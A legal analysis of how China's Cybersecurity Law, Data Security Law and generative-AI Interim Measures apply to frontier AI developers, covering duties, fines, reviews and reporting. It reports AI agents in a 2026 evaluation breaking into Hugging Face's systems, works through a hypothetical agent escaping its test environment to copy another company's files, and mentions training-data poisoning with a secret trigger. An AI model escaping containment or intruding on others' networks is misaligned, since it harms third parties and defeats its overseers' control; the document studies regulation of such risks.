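The law does not define the Chinese phrase, *zhuanmen yongyu*. On the natural reading, a general-purpose model falls outside the ban even if it can write an intrusion program, because it also translates documents, answers questions and repairs ordinary software. If capability alone were enough, the ban would also cover many programming tools and common security software, and the word "specifically" would be redundant.

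Someone arguing that the ban covers a model could focus on the version the developer supplies. If a company trained a general model further on examples of attacks, removed its refusals and sold it as an automated hacker, the original model's many lawful uses would be a poor defence. The police could also treat an agent built around a general model as a banned tool if its instructions and connected software served only to break into networks. These arguments cover only specialised products, so they do not make the ordinary release of a capable frontier model an offence.

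Article 29 also bars anyone who knows that others are endangering cybersecurity from giving them technical support, a ban that could affect general models. A developer that identifies a customer using its hosted model for an attack and continues the service would find it hard to defend itself. The Chinese text requires actual knowledge (*mingzhi*), so a developer that has failed to notice the attack is in a much better position. The publisher of a downloadable model may never learn who is using it, and usually cannot cut them off.

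### Intervention before harm

Under Article 58, authorities at provincial level or above may summon a network operator's legal representative or principal manager for an interview after an incident, or earlier if they discover that the network has "relatively significant security risks". The operator must then take the measures the authorities require and eliminate the danger.

For frontier AI, the problem is again which risks the law covers. CSET's translation describes a network that "poses" risks, which could easily include a model on that network that threatens outsiders. But the Chinese verb *cunzai* means "exist", so the more natural translation is that risks exist in the network. Either reading could cover a server with poor controls on an autonomous agent, but probably neither covers a well-protected server running a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because that risk does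 not concern networks.

Article 58 also has no penalty clause of its own. If the underlying problem breaches Article 23 or 27, an operator that refuses to correct it faces the higher fines in Article 61. Under Article 70, as translated into Japanese by the trade body JETRO, operators that obstruct lawful inspections face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if they refuse an order to correct their conduct or if the circumstances are serious. It is debatable whether ignoring advice given at an interview amounts to obstruction.

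### What a breach costs

The table gives the penalties for companies, except where it refers to individuals.

| Penalty article | Conduct | Initial sanction | More serious cases | Gravest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Ordinary operators' failures under Articles 23 and 27 | Correction order and warning; optional fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan after refusal to correct or harm | 500,000–2 million yuan for severe consequences; 2–10 million for exceptionally severe ones |
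| 62 | Malicious programs; failure to remedy or report defects; ending security maintenance early | Correction order and warning | 50,000–500,000 yuan after refusal to correct or harm | Same as Article 61, except for ending maintenance early |
| 66 | Intrusion, specialised tools and knowing assistance under Article 29 | Confiscation of gains and a fine of 100,000–1 million yuan; for individuals, up to 5 days' detention and an optional fine | For individuals, 5–15 days' detention and an optional fine of up to 1 million yuan | Criminal law applies if the conduct is a crime |
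| 69 | Failure to stop, remove, record or report prohibited content | Correction order, warning and notice of criticism; optional fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan after refusal to correct or in serious circumstances | 2–10 million yuan for exceptionally severe impact or consequences |

Article 69 mainly enforces Article 49, which requires operators to manage what their users publish. When an operator discovers information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, it must stop transmitting it, prevent its spread, keep records and report it. First-tier fines for breaching these content-control duties start at 50,000 yuan, which is the maximum first-tier fine for a network security failure under Article 61. Article 62 sets no first-tier fine for failing to report a product defect.

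The 2025 amendment increased the fines for both security and content failures. Under the 2016 text, an ordinary operator that neglected its security duties at first received only an order and a warning. If it refused to comply or caused harm, it could be fined up to 100,000 yuan. Fines for content failures were capped at 500,000 yuan. Fang Yu, an adviser to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes the law as the main statutory basis for content regulations and rules. He adds that the amendment made large-scale data leaks a new ground for punishment.

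The maximum fine for both security and content failures is now 10 million yuan, less than 1.5 million US dollars, and those directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan personally. The top tier applies to a security failure only if it has exceptionally severe consequences for cybersecurity, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. The theft of a frontier model's weights might qualify as large-scale data leakage, which falls in the tier below and carries a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. A content failure reaches the top tier if it has an "exceptionally severe impact", and Article 69 gives no example of such an impact. A regulator could therefore impose the maximum fine for a widely shared post without showing that any system was damaged.

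Suspension could cost a large developer far more than any of these fines. Article 69 lets the authorities suspend business, close a website or app, or revoke a licence in serious content cases. In the top penalty tier, they must order one of these measures as well as a fine. The Constitution and Law Committee had recommended deleting "may" from a draft clause on these orders, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the committee's report.

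Other articles allow suspension or loss of a licence for selling uncertified security equipment (Article 63), failing to verify users' identities (Article 64), and breaking the rules on security testing and vulnerability disclosure (Article 65). Articles 61 and 62 do not, so the authorities can shut down a messaging service that refuses to verify its users but cannot use these two articles to suspend a chatbot service as punishment for leaving a serious security flaw unrepaired. They might order the developer to disable the affected feature until it fixes the flaw, but the developer could argue that the order was a penalty rather than a correction.

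Article 66 also gives no power to suspend the company, but it bars anyone who receives a public-order penalty under it from working in cybersecurity management or key network operations for five years. After a criminal penalty, the ban lasts for life.

### Conduct abroad

The amendment also widened Article 77, which covers organisations and individuals outside mainland China. The 2016 version applied when they attacked, disrupted or otherwise endangered China's critical information infrastructure and caused severe consequences. As Inside Privacy explains, the new text covers any foreign conduct that endangers China's network security. Severe consequences are now required only for asset freezes and other special sanctions, which the Ministry of Public Security and other departments can impose.

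A foreign developer whose agent broke into an ordinary Chinese company's servers could therefore face liability, even if the company did not operate critical infrastructure. If a criminal used the developer's model for the same attack, Article 77 would clearly cover the criminal. It would cover the developer only if supplying the model also counted as engaging in activities that endanger China's cybersecurity, which is much harder to argue. The article does not extend the duties on ranked protection, defects and emergency plans to foreign laboratories with no network or service in China.

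### An AI agent that escapes during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to reports published that August by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation METR. Now suppose a developer in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent leaves its test environment, enters the servers of a logistics company in Wuhan and copies some business files. Nobody at the developer intended this, and the logistics company does not run critical infrastructure.

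Article 23 applied to the developer before the test began. If the developer had put nobody in charge of security or kept no network logs, the authorities could have warned it and fined it up to 50,000 yuan even if the agent had never escaped. Punishing it for weak containment would be harder. Article 23 requires technical measures against "network intrusions" without specifying whose networks they must protect, so a regulator could include intrusions that start on the developer's servers. The developer would reply that ranked protection is about defending its own network, which the agent did not damage. If the regulator's reading prevailed, the harm in Wuhan would raise the fine to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, with separate fines for the staff responsible. The logistics company might also be penalised if it had neglected its own defences.

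The product duty in Article 24 probably did not apply to the agent, because the developer had not yet provided it to anyone. But the duty would apply to a service the developer already sells based on the same model. Having discovered that the model may act outside its limits, the developer must decide whether that service has the same defect. If it does, the developer must fix it immediately and inform both users and the authorities. Under Article 62, a developer that failed to do so would first receive an order and a warning, and a fine if it refused to comply or the failure caused harm.

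Article 27 required the developer to have an emergency plan before the test. The authorities could fine it up to 50,000 yuan for not having one, even if the test had gone well. After the intrusion, the logistics company would have to report within four hours if the damage reached the "relatively major" level. The developer's duty to report is less clear because the reporting measures do not specify whether an operator must report harm that its system causes on someone else's network. A cautious developer would report anyway, since prompt reporting can reduce its penalty. But a few copied files might fall below the threshold, in which case the measures would not require either company to report to the cyberspace authorities.

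The police would look first to Article 29. Because the agent is neither an individual nor an organisation, the police would have to show that the developer "engaged in" illegal intrusion by running it. That wording fits deliberate conduct better than an accident. The argument would be much stronger if the agent had escaped once before and the developer had repeated the test without improving its controls. If the police succeeded, they could fine the company between 100,000 and 1 million yuan and detain the individuals directly responsible for up to fifteen days. The ban on supplying specialised tools would not apply, because the developer had not supplied the agent to anyone.

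Article 49 would not have helped, because the agent published no prohibited content. Under Article 58, the provincial authorities could have summoned the developer beforehand if they had learned that its test network had significant security risks. But the Cybersecurity Law did not require the developer to tell them about the test, get approval for it or check whether the agent could escape. The authorities would probably have learned of the danger only from an inspection, an informant or the intrusion.

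After the intrusion, the logistics company could also seek compensation under Article 76, which provides for civil liability when a violation of the law harms others. To do so, it would have to identify a duty that the developer had breached.

The outcome depends on where the developer and the servers are. If a laboratory abroad had run the test and its agent had entered the servers in Wuhan, Article 77 would be the main basis for action, and assets could be frozen only if the consequences were severe. If the agent from Hangzhou had instead entered a company's servers in Singapore, Article 29 could still apply, because the developer was using a network in China and the ban on entering "others' networks" is not limited to Chinese ones. The reporting duty would be more doubtful. According to Inside Privacy, the measures apparently cover only incidents within China's borders, so a Chinese developer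 might have no duty under them to report an intrusion that caused all its damage abroad.

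## The Data Security Law and its regulations

Developers process data to make AI models, so the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* can bind them long before anyone uses the finished model. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (NPCSC) passed the law on 10 June 2021, and it took effect that September. NPC Observer's record of the law's history, last updated in August 2025, lists the 2021 text as current.

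Most of the law's duties are short and general. The State Council added detail and some missing penalties in the Network Data Security Management Regulations ("the Regulations"), in force since 1 January 2025. They are an administrative regulation, so they can set far larger fines than a CAC rule could.

### What the law counts as data

Article 3 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Data processing includes collecting, storing, using, transmitting, providing and publishing data. Data security means keeping data effectively protected and lawfully used, and having the capacity to keep it that way.

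The law binds anyone who processes data in mainland China, whether or not they have customers. A developer that trains a model there and runs it only in-house is therefore subject to the law at both stages. Under Article 2, processing data abroad can also lead to liability if it harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations.

Two categories of data, national core data and important data, carry extra duties. National core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and Article 21 places it under stricter management. The article also provides for the protection of important data but does not define it. A national coordination mechanism works with ministries on a catalogue of important data, while regions and ministries draw up detailed lists for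 their own fields.

Article 62 of the Regulations introduced a general definition of important data. It covers data from a particular field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety if someone alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses it.

### Are model weights data?

Neither the law nor the Regulations mention model weights, so whether weights are covered depends on the definitions of data. The law's definition, "any record of information", seems wide enough to include a file of weights, which is electronic and records what the training process extracted from the training data. The Regulations define "network data" as electronic data processed or generated through networks, which describes the output of a training run quite well.

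Model weights are probably data under the law, though a Chinese court or regulator could decide otherwise. The best counterargument is that the law distinguishes data from technology. Article 16 refers to technology for developing and using data, and Article 28 to "new data technologies". A trained model could count as technology, since people value it for what it does and don't read its weights for information. But the two categories can overlap. A program's source code is technology, and a file of source code is also a record that someone can copy or steal, as is a file of weights.

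If so, the duty to protect data covers a developer's most valuable file. The Cybersecurity Law's network duties already cover that file, but the Data Security Law adds heavier penalties.

### Duties that carry fines

Article 27 requires anyone who processes data to set up a security management system covering every stage of processing, train staff, and take technical and other measures to keep the data secure. For processing over a network, these measures build on the Cybersecurity Law's ranked protection system. Companies that process important data must also name a person and a department responsible for its security.

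Article 29 requires companies to strengthen risk monitoring and to act immediately when they find risks such as data security defects or vulnerabilities. After a data security incident, they must also inform users and report to the authorities. *Translation* (2021), by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translates *loudong* in this article as "leaks", but "vulnerabilities" is closer. The difference matters because a company can find a vulnerability before any data has leaked.

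The monitoring duty in Article 29 requires a developer to look for problems, whereas the Cybersecurity Law's rule on product defects applies only once a provider has discovered one. But the duty covers only data security risks, such as an outsider altering the training data or an employee copying the weights. A developer could satisfy it in full without testing whether its model can plan a cyberattack.

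Article 45 punishes breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, starting with a correction order, a warning and an optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the company refuses to correct the problem or the breach has serious consequences, such as a large data leak, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the authorities may also suspend the business or revoke its licence. The Cybersecurity Law's penalties for ordinary security failures start lower and do not include suspension, so a regulator that wanted to shut down a negligent developer would do better to treat poorly protected weights as a data security failure.

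The Regulations also create a duty to report some dangers before they cause harm. Under Article 10, a company that finds a security defect, vulnerability or similar risk in its network product or service must report it within 24 hours if the risk involves harm to national security or the public interest. This is closer to California's SB 53 than the CAC's incident reporting measures are, because the company cannot wait for damage to occur. But Article 10 uses the same wording on defects as the Cybersecurity Law, so it is just as unclear whether a dangerous capability counts as a defect. Article 10 also covers only products and services that a company provides, so it probably excludes unreleased models.

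### Risk assessments

Article 30 requires companies that process important data to assess the risks periodically and send the authorities a report. The Regulations require this every year and specify what the report contains: the purpose, type, quantity and location of the data, the protective measures and how well they work, any risks and incidents, and transfers abroad. The report does not include the data itself. If the processing may endanger national security, Article 33 requires the authorities to order the company to correct it, stop processing the data (which could end a training run) or take other measures.

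The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued detailed rules in June 2026, which took effect on 20 August. According to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026), a company should consider a further assessment when a major change could harm data security, and official commentary gives the use of new technology, such as AI model training, as an example. Authorities at provincial level or above may order an assessment if the processing poses a significant risk to national security or the public interest. The rules encourage but do not require companies that handle only ordinary data to assess themselves every three years.

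These assessments resemble the risk assessments that frontier safety laws require only superficially, because the assessor examines different things. Under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's trial rules for its own sectors, assessors check whether the purpose, method and scope of data processing are lawful, proper and necessary. They also check management systems, technical protection and staff knowledge. An assessor could reasonably use the first check to ask why a company is training a model on pathogen data. But if the assessor accepted the explanation, no other check would require a test of the finished model.

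Chinese scholars have proposed adapting the assessments to generative AI. In *Research on the Standardization of Data Security Risk Assessment*, Yi and Yang (2026) propose a scheme organised around data and how it is processed. It would assess the processing activities and the company's management system, technical measures and protection of personal information. Even a scheme designed for generative AI can therefore leave out a model's capabilities.

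### An ethics duty with no fine

Article 28 is the law's closest provision to a general duty to develop AI responsibly. It requires data processing, and research and development of new data technologies, to promote economic and social development, improve people's well-being, and conform to social morality and ethics. The Chinese text uses *yingdang* ("shall"), and the duty falls on whoever does the processing or research. The duty extends beyond data security, so it could cover a project whose data is secure but whose purpose is dangerous.

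Article 45 does not mention Article 28, and none of the law's other penalties are tied to Article 28. They cover data exports, data brokers, refusing to give data to the police, and giving data to foreign courts without permission. Article 52 provides for civil liability when a breach of the law harms someone, and for police or criminal penalties if the conduct is an offence under other rules. The Regulations contain no counterpart to Article 28.

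An agency therefore cannot fine a developer merely because its research offends social ethics. If the data processing also carries relatively large security risks, the agency can summon the developer for a talk under Article 44 and require it to remove those risks. A person harmed by the research could sue, but would first have to persuade a court that wording as broad as "improve people's well-being" sets a standard a company can breach.

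Article 28 is still a more useful statutory basis than the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, because it already imposes a duty on companies. If the CAC required developers to review the ethics of a training project before starting it, the rule would implement that duty even on a strict reading of the Legislation Law. A rule about specific dangers, such as a model's help with biological weapons, would be harder to derive from a reference to ethics, but not unreasonably hard.

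Unless the legislature amended the law, the fine for breaking such a rule would have to come from a State Council regulation.

### The national security review

Article 24 grants the broadest power in the law. It provides for the state to set up a data security review system and conduct a national security review of any data processing that affects or may affect national security. The power covers every industry and all data, not only important data, and the authorities can use it before an incident occurs. Training a model is data processing, and publishing its weights is too if weights are data.

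The review could plausibly cover capability risk. If a training run were likely to produce a model that could disable power grids, the processing "may affect national security" in the ordinary sense of those words, even if all the training data were public. A developer could object that Article 24 creates a *data security* review, and that Article 3 confines data security to protection and lawful use. But the trigger is worded in terms of the processing's effect on national security, and the authorities would probably get the benefit of the doubt.

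The law does not name a reviewing body, though Article 5 gives overall coordination of data security to the central leadership body for national security. The Cybersecurity Review Measures set out a review procedure for some cases, such as share listings abroad.

Article 24 makes a review decision final if it was "made according to law". This most naturally means that a company cannot ask a higher agency to reconsider the decision or challenge it in court. A company might argue that an unlawful decision is not final, but Article 24 provides no forum for that argument. The article also does not require the authorities to announce a review or publish the result, so an AI developer could be reviewed without outsiders learning of it.

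Article 24 itself imposes no duty on companies, but Article 13 of the Regulations requires a company to undergo the review "in accordance with relevant state provisions" if its processing of network data affects or may affect national security. Under Article 56, a company that fails to do so can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 10 million yuan, and the authorities may also suspend its business.

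This is the clearest example so far of how a state-directed clause can become an enforceable duty. The legislature gave the state a task, and the State Council then required companies to take part and set a penalty for those that do not. The State Council could do the same with the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause. The remaining weakness is the reference to "relevant state provisions". If those provisions do not specify when developers must apply or what they must submit, an agency will find it hard to fine a developer for not applying. The authorities could still start a review themselves.

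### The duty over training data

Article 19 of the Regulations requires companies that provide generative AI services to strengthen the security management of training data and of the activities that process it, and to "take effective measures to prevent and handle network data security risks". The Interim Measures also set requirements for training data, but they are a departmental rule and rank below Article 19.

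Under Article 55, the cyberspace, telecommunications or police authorities penalise a violation by ordering a correction, giving a warning and confiscating any unlawful gains. If the company refuses to comply or the circumstances are serious, they may fine it up to 1 million yuan and suspend its business or revoke its licence.

Article 19 covers "network data security risks", a narrower category than it may sound. The Regulations do not define the term, but Article 9 lists the dangers to network data as alteration, destruction, leaks, illegal acquisition and illegal use. The duty clearly covers an attacker who adds corrupted examples to the training data so that the model later misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. This is one of the few AI safety problems that the text addresses directly. But a model trained on accurate, well-guarded data can still write code for cyberattacks, and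 Article 19 does not require anyone to check for that.

The wording also leaves out some developers. Article 19 binds providers of generative AI *services*, whereas Article 20 binds providers of "products and services". A company that only publishes weights for others to run could therefore argue that it supplies a product and that Article 19 does not apply. A company that trains a model only for internal research provides no service. Both would still have the general duties in Articles 27 and 29 of the Data Security Law.

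A recommended national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, gives more detailed security requirements for how developers collect, prepare and use pre-training and fine-tuning data.

Article 9 has more potential than Article 19 because it requires companies to prevent crimes that use network data as well as crimes that target it. If weights are network data, using a model to attack a hospital is arguably a crime of the first kind, and the developer had a duty to guard against it. Article 9's examples of protective measures are encryption, backups, access control and security certification, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of stolen customer records. But a developer would also use access control to keep dangerous customers away from a hosted model. No specific penalty applies to Article 9, so under Article 58 the authorities would have to use the penalties in the underlying laws, most likely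 Article 45 of the Data Security Law.

Article 51 of the Regulations allows the authorities to act before harm occurs. If a company's data processing carries relatively large security risks, they may require the company to suspend the service or improve its technical measures. Article 50 also allows them to inspect equipment and copy security records. The Data Security Law itself only allows them to hold a talk with the company and instruct it to remove the danger.

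The table lists the main penalties for companies.

| Duty | Penalty clause | First sanction | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect data, monitor risks, report incidents, assess important data (law, Articles 27, 29 and 30) | Law, Article 45 | Correction order and warning; optional fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan; optional suspension or loss of licence |
| Follow the rules on national core data (law, Article 21) | Law, Article 45 | 2–10 million yuan if the breach endangers national interests, with suspension or loss of licence depending on the case | Criminal liability if the conduct is a crime |
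| Serve public welfare and conform to ethics (law, Article 28) | None | None | None |
| Follow the rules on exporting important data (law, Article 31) | Law, Article 46 | Correction order and warning; optional fine of 100,000–1 million yuan | 1–10 million yuan; optional suspension or loss of licence |
| Undergo national security review (Regulations, Article 13) | Regulations, Article 56 | Correction order and warning; optional fine of 100,000–1 million yuan | 1–10 million yuan; optional suspension or loss of licence |
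| Secure generative AI training data (Regulations, Article 19) | Regulations, Article 55 | Correction order, warning and confiscation of unlawful gains | Fine of up to 1 million yuan; optional suspension or loss of licence |
| Identify and declare important data; assess risks before sharing it (Regulations, Articles 29 and 31) | Regulations, Article 57 | Correction order and warning; optional fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan; optional suspension or loss of licence |

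### Hazardous biological data and open weights

Suppose a company in Chengdu assembles a dataset that links changes in the genomes of dangerous viruses to how easily those viruses spread. It trains a model on the dataset, finds that the model is good at predicting which changes would make a virus more contagious, and publishes the weights. The Data Security Law covers this case separately, though biosecurity and export control law may also apply.

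The dataset fits the definition of important data fairly well. Someone who used it illegally could endanger public health, which the definition names. The company might reply that the danger is not *direct*, because a criminal would still need a laboratory and considerable skill, and that every sequence came from public databases. The second reply is weaker than it seems, since the definition refers to data of "a certain precision and scale", and a large, carefully labelled collection can be more dangerous than the scattered records it came from.

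In practice, whether data counts as important depends on the authorities' lists. Article 29 of the Regulations requires companies to identify and declare important data under the relevant state rules. If the authorities confirm that the data is important, they must notify the company or publish the designation. Lists so far tend to describe information. Beijing's 2024 list for data exports from its free-trade zone covers five fields, including medicine and AI training data, according to the law firm Han Kun (2024). The car section of the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) includes data on traffic near military zones and on the operation of charging networks, which is dangerous because of the facts it reveals.

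If the authorities designated the Chengdu dataset, the company would need a data security officer from its senior management and would have to assess the risks every year and before sharing the data with a partner. The authorities would have to intervene if they found that the training might endanger national security.

Training a model on important data does not automatically make its weights important data, but they might qualify in two ways. First, models sometimes memorise their training data, so a user may be able to extract parts of the dataset from the model. Publishing the weights would then also publish some of the important data, and the law would apply as it does to any other publication of important data.

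The second is to apply the definition to the weights, by asking what harm could follow if someone illegally used them. That harm depends on what the model can do, so a definition written for data such as traffic maps would become a test of capability. A ministry could list the weights of certain biological models as important data. Article 21 expressly tells ministries to make such lists, so the ministry would have firmer authority for this than for a testing rule based on the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause. The definition doesn't rule this out, but it would be a large step, and developers would have good reason to object that a list of sensitive data had become a licensing system for models.

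If the weights were important data, the company would have to pass a CAC security assessment before providing them to anyone abroad, under Article 37 of the Regulations. A company that breaks the export rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan in serious cases. DigiChina's translation omits this upper tier, so English readers may think the maximum fine for a company is 1 million yuan.

The company could also argue that the duties to assess risks before sharing and before exporting important data don't cover publishing it. The Regulations list "providing" and "publishing" data as separate kinds of processing, and these duties mention only providing. On a literal reading, a company would need an assessment to send important data to one foreign partner, but not to post it publicly online. A regulator would surely reject this argument, since a public download page provides the file to everyone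 who visits it.

Without a designation, the company is in a much stronger position. Article 37 exempts data from the export assessment if the company has followed the rules on identifying and declaring important data and the authorities have neither notified the company nor published a designation. Deliberately releasing the weights is also not a leak. People who download them decide how to use their own copies and become responsible for that processing. The ethics duty in Article 28 would still apply, but it carries no fine.

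Two variations on the case help show what the law regulates. In the first, another company builds a model with the same dangerous ability entirely from ordinary biology papers. It has no important dataset, so none of the extra duties apply unless a ministry has listed the model's weights as important data. In the second, a company uses the original hazardous dataset to train a model that only helps DNA manufacturers spot dangerous orders. That company has all the duties attached to the dataset, even though its model reduces risk. As the authorities currently apply the law, then, a company's duties depend mostly on the data used to train its model, and the model's capabilities matter only if officials use the definition of important data or the national security review to cover them.

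The review is the more likely of the two to stop the Chengdu release, because it requires no prior listing. But the authorities would have to learn of the model before the company published it. A company that handles only ordinary data does not send the authorities a yearly report, and the law does not expressly require it to announce a release.

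## The Interim Measures for generative AI services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services ("the Measures") are China's main rules specifically for generative AI. They apply only once a company offers a service to the public, whereas the Data Security Law's duties can begin on the first day of a training run. The Measures require an assessment of any service that could sway public opinion, which covers most public chatbots. If Chinese regulators wanted to check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, this assessment would be the obvious place to do it.

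### Origin and legal basis

The CAC published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final text that July with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 1 of the Measures, as published in the State Council's gazette, lists their legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and "other laws and administrative regulations." The Measures don't specify which provision of these laws supports which duty, so a company that doubted the basis for a duty would have to search all of them.

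Officials explained their reasons for the Measures in a published interview, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They cited Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to value the development of artificial general intelligence and to guard against risks. They then listed four problems: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination.

Despite their name, the Interim Measures have no expiry date, and the CAC does not appear to have revised or replaced them by December 2026. The CAC still cited them as the basis for its work in its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By the end of October, 1,245 services had completed the filing procedure, 133 of them in the previous two months.

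### Services to the public

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

The drafters chose this exclusion deliberately. The April draft covered the research, development and use of generative AI products to serve the public. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Han Kun, shows that the drafters deleted "research and development". A second Han Kun analysis, *平衡与发展* (2023), attributes the exclusion to public comments and predicts that it will considerably lighten developers' compliance burden. The CAC would therefore struggle to argue that the Measures cover an internal model by implication.

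Who counts as "the public" is less clear. Article 22's definition of providers includes those who offer a service through a programming interface, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. A developer that sells such access to anyone is probably serving the public. A developer that supplies only a few banks, for their own staff, could argue that it is not serving the public.

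A developer that only publishes weights supplies a model rather than a service, so whoever hosts the model for the public becomes the provider. If the developer also runs its own chatbot, the Measures cover the chatbot but probably not the downloadable copy, even though users can remove the copy's safeguards. The Measures don't cover a Chinese company that offers its model only to customers abroad. They do cover foreign services that reach users in China, but the CAC's remedy under Article 20 is to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking.

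Some of the duties apply to training, before any service exists. Articles 7 and 8 regulate training data and its labelling, and Article 4 covers discrimination in algorithm design. Because Articles 7 and 8 bind "providers", a developer that launches a chatbot can be liable for how it trained the underlying model. If it never launches one, the Measures do not apply, and regulators must rely on other laws.

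### The duties and the risks they name

The table classifies the main duties by whether they concern prohibited content or dangerous capabilities. Duties marked "Neither" concern something else, such as privacy or fairness.

| Article | Duty | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Generate no prohibited content, such as subversion, advocacy of terrorism, obscenity or false information | Content control |
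| 4(2) | Prevent discrimination in design, training and service | Neither |
| 4(3) | Respect intellectual property and compete fairly | Neither |
| 4(4) | Respect others' rights and do not endanger their physical or mental health | Neither, though the reference to health is broad |
| 4(5) | Improve transparency, accuracy and reliability | Neither |
| 7 | Use lawful data and base models, obtain consent for personal information, and improve data quality | Neither |
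| 8 | Set clear labelling rules, check the labels and train the staff | Neither |
| 14, first paragraph | Stop and remove illegal content, retrain the model and report | Content control |
| 14, second paragraph | Act against users who use the service for illegal activities, and report them | Capability risk in part, after discovery |
| 17 | Undergo a security assessment and file the algorithm | Content control, as regulators now apply it |
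| 19 | Explain the training data and algorithm to inspectors and assist them | Neither |

The emphasis on content follows from Article 9, which gives providers the responsibilities of a "producer" of online information. The law treats a chatbot's provider much like a publisher of whatever the model writes, so the provider cannot argue, as a search engine's operator can, that it merely found a page someone else wrote.

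Article 4(4) comes closest to a general duty not to cause harm. It applies to both providing and using a service, and the harm need not come from prohibited words. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's equipment, its provider could have breached this duty even if the agent wrote nothing objectionable. But the article lists health alongside portraits, reputation, honour and privacy, which suggests that the drafters had injuries to particular people in mind. It also requires no precautions, so a developer that skipped a safety test would not breach it by that alone.

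Article 7 could help regulators keep hazardous material out of training data. Its last item requires providers to follow the "relevant regulatory requirements" of the competent departments when processing this data. An agency might use this to tell providers to remove papers on making viruses more contagious. The agency would still need a basis in a higher-ranking legal norm to add such an obligation, and it would have to rely on a published provision to punish a breach.

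Labelling can affect a model's safety because developers often pay people to judge its answers and then train it on those judgements, including judgements about which requests it should refuse. Article 8 requires providers to set clear labelling rules and spot-check the labelling. Apart from the Measures' other requirements, it leaves the content of the rules to the provider, so a provider could meet it with labelling rules that never mention weapons.

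Under the second paragraph of Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service, as the law and its user agreement allow. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. This paragraph covers a fraudster who has a chatbot write messages to his victims, even if no single message is illegal.

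However, the duty applies only once a provider discovers misuse, and Article 14 does not require the provider to search for it. The article's two paragraphs also set different remedies. A provider that finds illegal content must correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model. If it finds illegal use, it must deal with the user but has no express duty to change the model, so another user with the same plan could get the same help.

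### The assessment before launch

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". Their providers must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms. They must also file changes and cancellations.

The wording comes from news regulation. The CAC's 2017 rule on new technology in internet news services (*互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*) bases the level of an assessment on the technology's news and public opinion attributes, its capacity for social mobilisation, and the resulting "information content security risks". The assessor then reviews the company's systems for managing information security. This worked reasonably well for news apps, whose main danger is what they spread and how many people see it.

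Article 17 covers AI services based on their influence on the public, not their power to cause other kinds of harm. A general chatbot qualifies easily because it can discuss politics with millions of people. A public website that designs proteins for biologists probably has no capacity to mobilise anyone, so its provider could argue that Article 17 does not apply, however dangerous some of the designs are. The provider might also question whether a protein sequence is "content" under Article 2.

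A technical document from February 2024 specified what the assessment should cover. It set requirements for training data, the model and safety measures, according to Jia Kai's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, a policy paper from Tsinghua University. Jia considers the document an important first step but notes that it was not mandatory and that its effect depended on how regulators and companies used it. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, now gives fuller requirements. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter ones amid fierce competition and rapid changes to models.

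According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard covers 31 risks concerning content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. These five subjects match the five paragraphs of Article 4 almost exactly. No paragraph specifically covers weapons or hacking, so regulators would have to fit a new category for either one under national security in the first paragraph or health in the fourth.

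The procedure is lighter for an application that directly calls a model that has already completed filing, because the local cyberspace office only registers the application. By the end of October 2026, 955 applications had used this route, according to the CAC. This is sensible for a travel company that adds a chatbot to its website. It is riskier for an agent that connects the same model to a web browser, a payment account and a programming environment, since these tools may let the model do things that nobody tested when its developer filed it.

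### A foundation for checking frontier models?

Zhang and colleagues regard Article 17 as the beginning of a system for preventing AI disasters. They argue that the Measures help China prepare for emergencies by giving the government oversight of how companies develop frontier AI and by requiring providers to have their models evaluated before release.

The claim about development is overstated. Article 2 excludes development unless the developer provides a public service, and the assessment examines a service that is nearly ready to launch.

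The claim about evaluations before release is stronger. The CAC has handled more than a thousand filings, so it has a working procedure and experience blocking launches until companies satisfy it. Many of China's leading AI companies offer public chatbots and cannot easily avoid the procedure. Article 17 also leaves the content of the assessment to "relevant state provisions", so the CAC could extend the assessment by issuing a new provision without amending the Measures.

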